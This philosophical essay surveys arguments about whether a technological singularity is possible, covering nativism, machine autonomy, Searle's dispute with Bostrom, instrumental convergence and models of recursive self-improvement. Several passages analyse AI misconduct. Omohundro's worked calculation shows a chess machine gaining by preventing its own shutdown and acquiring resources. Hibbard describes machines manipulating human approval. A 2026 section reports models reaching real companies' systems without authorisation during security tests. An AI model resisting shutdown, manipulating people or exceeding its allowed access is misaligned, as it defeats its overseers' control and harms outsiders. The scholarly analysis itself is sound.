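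The philosopher Edward Feser, in First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, traces the theory back to associationism, the old empiricist view that thought consists of linked impressions. Spelke's doubt about learning abstract ideas applies here, but Feser objects instead that such a system can form only images, which aren't concepts. A mental image of a triangle has to be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, while the concept covers them all. Nothing in the image determines whether it stands for triangles, black triangles or a dunce cap. Likewise, the PEAR recogniser might stand for the fruit, the word, or shapes that look like the word.

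Locke and his successors struggled to explain how the mind can have an idea of a triangle in general, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that neural networks have shown how to solve this problem. In "Empiricism without Magic" (2018), he describes how a convolutional network repeatedly filters an image, discarding differences of position, size and angle. By the last layers, it responds to very different triangles in nearly the same way, and this response isn't a picture of any particular triangle. This explains how an idea can be general but not how it can be exact, since such a network may well classify a figure with slightly curved sides as a triangle.

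Feser's point about the dunce cap applies to much more than Kurzweil's theory. He says that any system of material processes allows several interpretations, which would include the brain. He accepts this and concludes that abstract thought isn't a material process at all. A reader who doesn't accept that conclusion can't use the argument against machines alone. Kripke's argument about addition raised the same difficulty. Feser also repeated the complaint, fair at the time but no longer, that pattern-recognition systems worked only within narrow limits.

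Buckner defends what he calls moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). Locke described the mind at birth as white paper, without ideas, but he never denied that people are born with general powers such as perception and memory. Buckner adds imagination, attention and empathy, and argues that a network with counterparts of these powers could learn the rest. On this view, the mind has inborn structure, but that structure is not specialised. An empiricist of this sort can accept AlphaZero's tree search as a crude form of imagination, so Marcus's evidence counts only against versions of empiricism that allow less inborn structure than Buckner's does.

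### Hanna's living minds

Robert Hanna, the philosopher who praised Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning, thinks that the inborn capacities that matter belong to living bodies. Hanna (2026), in *The Myth of AI, The Future of Human Intelligence*, lists seven: consciousness, self-consciousness, caring, sensing (with memory and imagination), conceptual thought, the will, and free agency. His central argument is short:

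1. Only a living organism can have these capacities.
2. Digital computers are mechanisms and not organisms.
3. So no digital computer can equal or exceed people in these capacities, even in principle.

Hanna's argument depends on the claim about organisms, which he regards as a metaphysical necessity. Bishop and Nasuto's similar view that consciousness needs a metabolism has the same weakness, because nobody has shown why a life process should be essential to thinking. Hanna grants that computers do some things faster and more accurately than people, but says this matters no more to philosophy than the fact that machines can lift heavier weights. But if designing better computers is one of those things, an intelligence explosion could happen without any of the seven capacities.

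Some of Hanna's other arguments do set limits on performance, but they are weaker. He holds that no digital system can turn its input into something of a better kind, such as falsehood into truth. But phones do something like this when they use error-correcting codes to repair garbled signals. Hanna could answer that the right message was already implicit in the signal, but people also rely on information they already have when they correct a mistake.

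He also claims that people can perform operations that no computer can, including solving the halting problem. There is no evidence that anyone can solve it in general. Mathematicians took until 2024 to work out which Turing machines with just five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape, and they used a computer to check the proof.

### Evolved, built in or learned

Defenders of machine learning often say that evolution is a form of learning. A child's brain comes with the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so a model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Once trained, a model can learn a new word from one example, much as a child does. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that networks develop the mechanism for this only after 2.5 to 5 billion pieces of text, far more than any BabyLM model may be trained on.

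Marcus considers this one of the weakest replies he has heard. He says that if "learning" covers evolution, it might as well cover the formation of rocks, and that evolution is a way of producing inborn structure, not an alternative to it. He is right that calling evolution "learning" doesn't make the structure disappear. But the comparison does weaken the argument from data budgets, because it explains the child's head start as something an engineer can hope to reproduce by training.

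The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who calls this the genomic bottleneck, argued in 2019 that genes can't specify the connections one by one and must instead encode rules for wiring a brain that learns quickly. A few hundred megabytes could hold some inborn knowledge, but it seems more likely that they hold compact biases.

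Engineers can also deliberately build structure into models, as Marcus recommends, though the right structure has proved hard to find. Yang and colleagues gave small models three biases in turn: preliminary training on nested brackets, an attention mechanism guided by grammatical trees, and a short memory that gradually lengthened, as a child's does. All three improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the rules in the nativists' examples. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another kind of preliminary training made models somewhat more biased towards natural languages, although in one test the impossible version was still easier for them.

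The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that such efforts are usually a mistake. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built in their own knowledge of the field, gained a little, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He thought two methods, search and learning, would keep improving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people had designed the convolution behind the successes in vision, so those systems still relied on human insight, only in a different place.

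A 2020 experiment at Google supports both of them. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers to classify images without convolution. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks, but with 300 million they did better. The structure built into convolutional networks substituted for data, and enough data made it unnecessary. If that holds more widely, inborn structure explains why children need so little experience, but a machine with far more experience could manage without it.

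### Whether there is another route

Nativism doesn't support step 5, the claim that a machine without a mind like ours can't surpass people. Marcus himself leaves open whether AGI needs anything like human inborn machinery. Rapaport quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence."

A very inefficient learner can still surpass everyone, as AlphaZero did at chess. It trained by playing 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. AlphaZero played them in nine hours and then beat Stockfish, a program already stronger than any human.

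Needing many examples is a bigger handicap where nobody can produce them at will. A doctor who meets a new disease may have a dozen patients to learn from, and a diplomat in a crisis has no earlier run of the same crisis to study. A machine that needed thousands of cases would be little use to either, so poor data efficiency could hold AI back in such work even if it excels elsewhere. AI research is closer to chess, because a machine can test a change to a small program as often as its computing power allows, although the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat many times.

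## Whether machines can be autonomous

Many people who predict the singularity expect superintelligent machines to act on their own, and perhaps to take over. Several critics reply that a machine can't act on its own, because its only aims are the ones people give it. How much this counts against the prediction depends on what "autonomous" means.

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can do its job for a long time without supervision. A self-driving car has this operational autonomy if it chooses its own lane and speed, even though a passenger chose the destination. Operational autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers can measure it, for example by counting the hours a system works before a person has to step in.

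Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by autonomy. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, asks how a word that Kant chose for something essentially human came to describe technology. For Kant, people are autonomous when they obey a law they give themselves as rational beings, instead of just following their desires or someone else's orders. He also thought that only rational beings can set ends for themselves. Self-determination here means having ends of one's own and being able to revise them.

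An end can be someone's own even if it came from outside. A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may think it over at thirty and decide she does want to be a doctor. If self-determination required ends that owed nothing to upbringing or biology, people wouldn't have it either. *Are we heading toward an autonomization of machines?* similarly argues that none of us would really be free if freedom required being our own law in the strict sense.

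The philosopher Michael Wheeler thinks that a superintelligence could turn against humanity in the way people fear only if it had full autonomy. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from an account by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, who held that a system is more autonomous the more its behaviour depends on mechanisms that

- its own past experience has shaped,
- arise within the system instead of coming from an outside designer, and
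- the system can examine and change.

Current language models have each of Boden's features to some degree. Training shapes them, nobody writes their inner mechanisms by hand, and they can reread their notes and change their approach to a task. Wheeler doesn't think these features are enough, because a fully autonomous agent must also form its own plan of life and adapt it from experience. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, although he admits nobody knows what would make the plan the machine's own.

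The two senses of autonomy are easy to confuse, as in this argument for a machine takeover:

1. AI systems can work for longer and longer without supervision.
2. So they are becoming autonomous.
3. An autonomous agent pursues ends of its own.
4. So AI systems will come to pursue ends of their own, possibly against ours.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if "autonomous" means operational autonomy, and step 3 is true only if it means self-determination. A car that drives for a year without help has operational autonomy, but it does not start choosing its own destinations.

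Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and infer that a machine without ends of its own can't do much harm by itself. Nobody thinks that the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had aims of its own. Wheeler describes how its software classified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but the engineers, fearing false alarms, had given it no way to do so.

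### Who sets the aims

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argues in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) that machines are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, because they carry out aims that people have set. Learning doesn't obviously change this. AlphaZero discovered strategies that its programmers had never thought of, but they had set winning as its goal.

A learning system can still end up with an aim that nobody set. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun, in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the right-hand end. The program had become very good at reaching the end of the level, which was only meant to be a way of getting the coin. Ganascia is right that the program had no self-determination,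 since it didn't choose this aim. But its designers didn't choose it either, so it is misleading to say that machines simply carry out the aims people set.

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) give a longer list of what computers lack, including purpose, curiosity, imagination, humour and emotion. They conclude that AI systems have no goals or feelings and therefore can't act and don't care. They also argue that computers never created a language because they have no desire to communicate, and that without language they can't talk to themselves or become conscious.

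Part of Braga and Logan's argument depends on whether words like "curious" describe feelings or behaviour. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a program that was rewarded for reaching situations whose outcome it couldn't yet predict. It learned to get partway through a level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward for the game itself. Braga and Logan could fairly deny that it felt curious, but it explored as a curious player would. Language models also now write long notes to themselves while they work, in a language they didn't create. Nor does it follow that a machine can't act because it doesn't care, since a car can act without caring about anything.

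### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle had argued against Kurzweil in 1999 that software is not a mind. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an essay called "What Your Computer Can't Know", and used much the same argument to dismiss the danger. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To set out to destroy people, a machine would need real beliefs, desires and motives.
2. Only conscious beings have these.
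3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer could really want to destroy people.
5. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up by themselves and kill us.

Searle wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aeroplane or wins at chess, but he thought that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence has to show that the malice could be real. He didn't deny that people could program robots to kill. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises his view as being that computers are dangerous only in the way that fire and nuclear reactions are, because people can misuse them.

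Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied within weeks. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) says that Searle has things backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. His examples don't involve malice. A machine that works for human approval might change people so that they approve of whatever it does, because that is easier. Another might deceive itself about its surroundings so that everything seems to be going well. Hibbard also expected people to be careless about these risks when using such machines to compete with each other.

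Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, raised a different difficulty in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Searle had contrasted a computer model of a heart with an artificial heart, which really pumps blood. O'Gorman noted that even an artificial heart copies only some of what a heart does, and may not skip a beat when its owner is terrified. If an artificial heart can be real enough for its purpose without copying everything, a machine might be a real enough opponent without copying human consciousness. O'Gorman himself was more worried that people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires.

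Searle's supporters can still fairly ask why anyone would expect a machine without desires to turn on people. Humans fight for power because they want things, and it would be a mistake to assume that machines want things too. A reply in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Searle asks for too much, since Bostrom only needs machines to have "motivation" in a sense that would make them pursue the wrong goals. It adds that Searle compared a person with a spell-checker to show that no computer has psychological states, and that this comparison is weak evidence about more advanced systems.

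Daniel Dennett described a sense in which machines can have motives. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both methods are too slow to use during a game. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts what a system does, then the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

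Searle thought this confused real desires with a figure of speech, as when people say that water "wants" to run downhill. Dennett could answer that talk of wanting adds nothing to the physics of water, whereas a chess player who ignores what the computer is trying to do will lose. This doesn't prove that the computer has desires in Searle's sense, but it does mean that describing a machine's goals can help people anticipate what it is about to do, which is all that Bostrom's argument requires.

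The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord also published a refutation of Searle's review, and the philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen then published a refutation of Bringsjord's. In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen argues that a Turing machine can't compute information that has consequences unless someone observes its output. He treats information as a property of signs, which need minds to interpret them, and thinks this was overlooked by both Bostrom and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's. His argument resembles the claim that a machine computes only in the eyes of its users, and neither limits what a machine can physically do.

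### Floridi on agency without intelligence

Searle denied that computers have either intelligence or agency. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, denies only that they have intelligence. He thinks AI has separated the ability to complete tasks successfully from the need to be intelligent while doing so. A dishwasher gets plates clean without washing them as a person would, and he says programs likewise succeed at Go without playing as a person would. In his view, today's technology has no intelligence, just as an abacus has none, and adding more of that technology won't produce any.

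Floridi says machines have succeeded because people have wrapped the world in sensors, data and software until it suits them. In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books answering Searle's review, he wrote that the pressing problem is what our environments are "gradually enabling them [machines] to achieve". Searle's reply focused on Floridi's theory of information and did not address this point.

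If Floridi is right, AI should do best where people have already arranged things for computers. Programming fits this well, since software consists entirely of things a computer can read and test. But his explanation doesn't set a firm limit on where AI can do well, because more and more office and scientific work also takes place on computers, and machines that write software can help extend the environment that suits them.

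Floridi's dispute with Chalmers is partly about words. What Floridi calls successful agency would count as intelligence on Chalmers's behavioural definition. Floridi anticipates this objection and says that if thinking just means getting tasks done, the debate is about language. But he also concludes that people can disregard apocalyptic visions of AI, and that the serious risk is human misuse. A definition alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a powerful agent that doesn't understand what it is doing could cause a disaster even while everyone was using it as intended.

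### Aims that lead to other aims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that machines could cause trouble without malice. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power.

A machine could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it had no wish to live. Suppose that it picks whichever plan leads to the most expected wins, and that it would win 1,000 games if left running. A 10% chance that someone will switch it off halfway reduces its expected number of wins to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950. A plan that prevents the interruption is therefore better, as long as it sacrifices fewer than 50 wins. Getting more hardware and preventing changes to its goal would also help it to win.

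Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with almost any final goal have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. He combined it with the claim that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. His best-known example is a superintelligence tasked with making paper clips that turns the Earth into factories for them without hating anyone. Searle could object that a machine doesn't really have reasons, but one can state the argument without that word: a thorough search for plans that produce many paper clips will tend to find plans that involve more resources.

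This gives Searle's supporters the reason they asked for, but it applies best to a machine that tries to get as much of something as possible, considers every means and looks far ahead. A machine with a small task and a deadline has much less to gain from extra resources. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to check what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found some tendency to preserve their desires and keep their options open, but none to pursue the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the argument gives at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

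The dangerous machine that Omohundro and Bostrom describe is almost the opposite of a self-determining one. It wouldn't revise its final goal, because any revision would be a loss by the standard of that goal. Similarly, a parent who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if she would be content afterwards. Some philosophers doubt that a highly intelligent agent would hold on to its goals so rigidly, since people often reconsider even their deepest aims as they learn more. If machines did the same, they would be harder to predict, though not necessarily more hostile. Kant thought that an autonomous being would recognise other people as ends in themselves, so a machine that met his standard might be safer than one with a fixed goal such as making paper clips.

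### Organisms and the uses of things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), scientists who study living systems, argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that a machine without goals of its own will also fail at ordinary practical tasks. They start with what they call a Kantian whole, a system whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. In a cell, for example, enzymes speed up the reactions that build the cell's parts, including more enzymes. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Roli and colleagues think this gives even a bacterium goals, though they don't suppose it is conscious.

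Their argument from goals to a limit on AI runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires an agent to choose goals and to find new ways of using things to reach them.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only work out the consequences of the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use.
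5. So no algorithm can be an AGI.

Their main example is an engine block. It belongs in a car, but it could also serve as a tractor chassis or a heavy paperweight, its cylinders could hold wine bottles, and its corners could crack coconuts. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight isn't enough to infer that it can crack coconuts, since the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard edges.

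Suppose a robot has to open coconuts. Throwing them at the wall doesn't work, and the only other object around is an engine block that the robot uses as a paperweight. The robot can move about at random. It may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but also that it slides to the left when pushed. The robot has no way to know that only the first fact matters. If opening a coconut takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. Roli and colleagues conclude that it could succeed only by luck.

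Programmers could tell the robot that the block has sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit sharp corners, and that coconuts are breakable. The robot could then deduce what to do. But Roli and colleagues say it would have discovered nothing, because this use of the block was already in its program.

This sets the standard for discovery too high. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Anyone who knows the alphabet has "predefined" all of them, yet finding one worth reading can still be an achievement. The same applies to a person who knows that sharp edges break shells and then looks for a sharp edge. If the robot's solution isn't new because it follows from what the robot knew, the person's isn't new either.

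Roli and colleagues compare a computer's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together only in fixed ways. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can use the bricks in ways that nobody could list. But a machine that acts on physical objects isn't limited to fixed combinations either. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program to evolve electronic circuits, keeping those that came closest to producing a regular oscillating signal. One of the successful circuits turned out to be a radio that picked up an oscillation from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The program contained no information about circuit boards receiving radio waves, and it found this use by testing circuits, without understanding anything.

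Roli and colleagues could reply that Bird and Layzell chose the goal and how to measure success. They answer the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified in the same way, and the answer is correct. But it changes the question from whether a machine can find new uses to whether it can choose its own goals. The robot already had a goal, opening coconuts, and was supposed to have trouble finding the means.

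They also claim that an AI's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own internal history. A critic in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on LessWrong, answers that a language model has plenty of internal history in the weights it learned during training and the text it is working with. Counting the weights as mere input would treat machines and people differently, as Carchidi's claim about stimuli does.

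Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, again argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make their own parts. This is a reasonable account of why hunger matters to an animal, but nobody has shown that only a system that makes its own parts can pursue a goal effectively. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that no experiment could distinguish a living agent from a sophisticated algorithm that mimics one. They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, such as how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the theory in biology, but if an algorithm could mimic an agent that well, its lack of agency would not limit what it could do.

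Their argument concerns algorithms, so it doesn't rule out machines built from living cells, and they are curious and apprehensive about what those might do. They think an AGI that chose its own goals would, by definition, not share our interests. That claim is too strong, since people choose their own goals and still often want the same things.

### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 AI systems had enough operational autonomy to cause serious trouble. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the real internet. In each run, a single model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours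 of active time.

Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or were trying to evade oversight.

The models had operational autonomy, but there is no evidence of self-determination. Ganascia could rightly say that they were carrying out an aim people had given them, but the incidents show how little protection that gives. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to break into real companies, and it happened without anyone misusing them, although people had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The harm didn't depend on whether the models had real motives in Searle's sense.

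The incidents only partly support Omohundro's reasoning. The models took harmful steps that nobody had asked for because those steps seemed to help with the task, which is the pattern he described. But they pursued one exercise at a time, and Anthropic didn't report any general drive to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

Anthropic's investigation also bears on the dispute between Searle and Dennett. In July the company said that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, so its researchers returned to particular points in the runs, changed the evidence the models saw and watched whether they acted differently. This is close to Dennett's method, which attributes to a system the beliefs that best predict its behaviour. Searle would deny that the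 models believed anything, but he would still need the same experiments to find out when they would stop attacking.

One of the models did stop its attack immediately after identifying the systems as real. This might suggest that it put an end of its own, not harming outsiders, above its assigned task. But developers train models to avoid harm, so that aim could also have been assigned, or the model could have adopted it as people adopt what their parents teach them. The aim wasn't very stable, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same attack.

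## Whether intelligence can keep growing through self-improvement

A machine with no mind and no ends of its own might still be good at designing AI. Whether it would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Critics who doubt that each improvement would help enough can still accept most of the rest of the prediction. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable.

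### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think nothing could grow in an intelligence explosion, because they doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among these doubters. Nunn and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen also worried that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, which for Nunn was culture and for Heylighen a body. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems.

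In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that nobody can combine all these abilities into one score without making arbitrary choices. For example, if a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at handling objects, and a person scores 50 and 70, the person is ahead by 60 to 55 when both abilities count equally. If mathematics counts three times as much, the machine is ahead by 72.5 to 55. Without a single ordering from less to more intelligent, they say, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

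Chalmers replies with the version of his argument that needs only one capacity, such as programming ability. He calls this capacity *G* and requires it to be self-amplifying, meaning that if one system has 10% more *G* than another, the best system it can create must also have at least 10% more *G* than the best the other can create. If *G* grows by 10% each generation, 49 generations are enough to increase it a hundredfold.

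I think this is a good reply, because an explosion in the ability to do AI research would matter even if nobody could say how intelligent the machines were overall. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others, so the explosion could produce a machine that is superhuman at AI research and still poor at much else.

Walsh and Chalmers both point out that whether growth in intelligence counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 grow exponentially, but their base-10 logarithms, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly. Chalmers therefore limits his argument to scales that fit people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition gives little help in deciding whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

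Speed is easier to measure than intelligence, but it isn't the same thing. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of simulated people on a computer that keeps getting faster. If everything in their world speeds up equally, they notice no change, and people outside soon can't follow events there. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody experiences one. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, adds that a dog still wouldn't play chess if it thought faster.

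Chalmers responds by imagining a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if it were no more intelligent than they were, its arrival would be close to a singularity. Extra speed does little for a dog, which can't do research, but it would greatly help a machine that can.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument depends most on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, capacity multiplies by 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 13,800, after 100 generations. If each gain is instead only 80% of the previous one (10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on), capacity levels off at about 1.63 times its starting value.

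| Generations | Capacity if every gain is 10% | Capacity if each gain is 80% of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.54 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 1.63 |

The two columns are similar at first, but the second never exceeds about 1.63, however many generations follow. In Walsh's harsher example, each improvement is half the last, and the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence, assuming the first improvement is no more than half the starting level. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same objection to Chalmers, that a series of shrinking gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every step to be at least as large as a fixed minimum. That answers the logical objection, but he still needs a reason to believe that the steps will be that large.

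Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for certain kinds of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But it can't be true of every skill, as a teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley showed with a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" would be better than anyone at teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so it would train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how far the process could go. Designing AI may be different, since engineers can change the machine's "brain" as well as what it learns, but that claim needs its own evidence.

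Chalmers's main evidence is the example of Alan Turing. He argues that Turing was only somewhat better than the average person at designing things, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. A small difference in ability therefore led to a huge difference in results. Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It is therefore compatible with the gains shrinking later.

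Thorstad also finds Chalmers's Turing example confused. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence brings design ability. If Chalmers means design ability throughout, it is unclear whether Turing's machines had any, or whether Turing's advantage over an average person was small. I think Thorstad is right that the example gives the thesis almost no support. Chalmers himself said he had no knockdown argument for it, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it.

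Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but they were no better at improving neural networks, and people had done that work. In 2025, however, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent based on a language model, found changes to algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That gain is far too small to start an intelligence explosion, but it shows that the ability to do a task and the ability to improve the system that does it are no longer separate.

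### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that machine intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to far surpass human intelligence. He first argues that anyone who predicts such growth needs strong evidence, because very fast growth rarely continues over many orders of magnitude. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off.

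The burden depends on which prediction one defends. Bostrom thinks superintelligence will probably emerge within minutes, days, months or at most years of human-level AI, while Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad himself calculates that an ability that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. That would be fast enough for Chalmers's prediction, and computing has sustained similar growth before.

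Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish in shallow water go first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period this took about eighteen times as much research effort. Thorstad adds that having machines do the research wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, regardless of who works on it.

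The semiconductor figures can also support the other side. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, a two-million-fold increase. If the research workforce had grown at the same rate, it would have far exceeded the eighteen-fold growth that was enough to sustain the doubling. The number of human researchers doesn't grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers running on chips might. So whether intelligence can keep growing depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

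Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days and machines do 90 days' worth of the work a thousand times faster. That part now takes about two hours, but the project still takes just over ten days. Thorstad expects many such obstacles in AI, including algorithms that are already close to optimal and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

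Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes the chip harder to power without overheating. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually run into limits like these. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. Walsh replies that we have equally little reason to assume the limits are far above us. The limits on transistors matter less if progress comes from better software, which can run on existing chips.

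Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. Similarly, a leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

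This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore increases its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad could rightly answer that odds of winning aren't intelligence either, but then the straight line on the chess graph doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly. His point about transistors is stronger, because it shows that we can't infer the growth of intelligence from the growth of hardware.

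### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom's argument for a fast explosion, which Thorstad also criticises, uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the design work itself, so optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. But if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup>, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

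Bostrom's example assumes that recalcitrance falls. Human designers keep contributing as before, while the machine's contribution starts out equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody thinks intelligence could really become infinite, but the example shows how much the predicted growth depends on the assumption about recalcitrance.

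Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance inadequate. Some describe plausible but limited improvements. Engineers could give a machine better hardware or let it read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and isn't superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough, or that a machine might suddenly become able to apply its general reasoning to improving itself. Thorstad says these suggestions restate the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it.

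Bostrom also appeals to history. He supposes that computers have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, which would mean that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence. Thorstad replies that capacity isn't intelligence and that design effort rose eighteen-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

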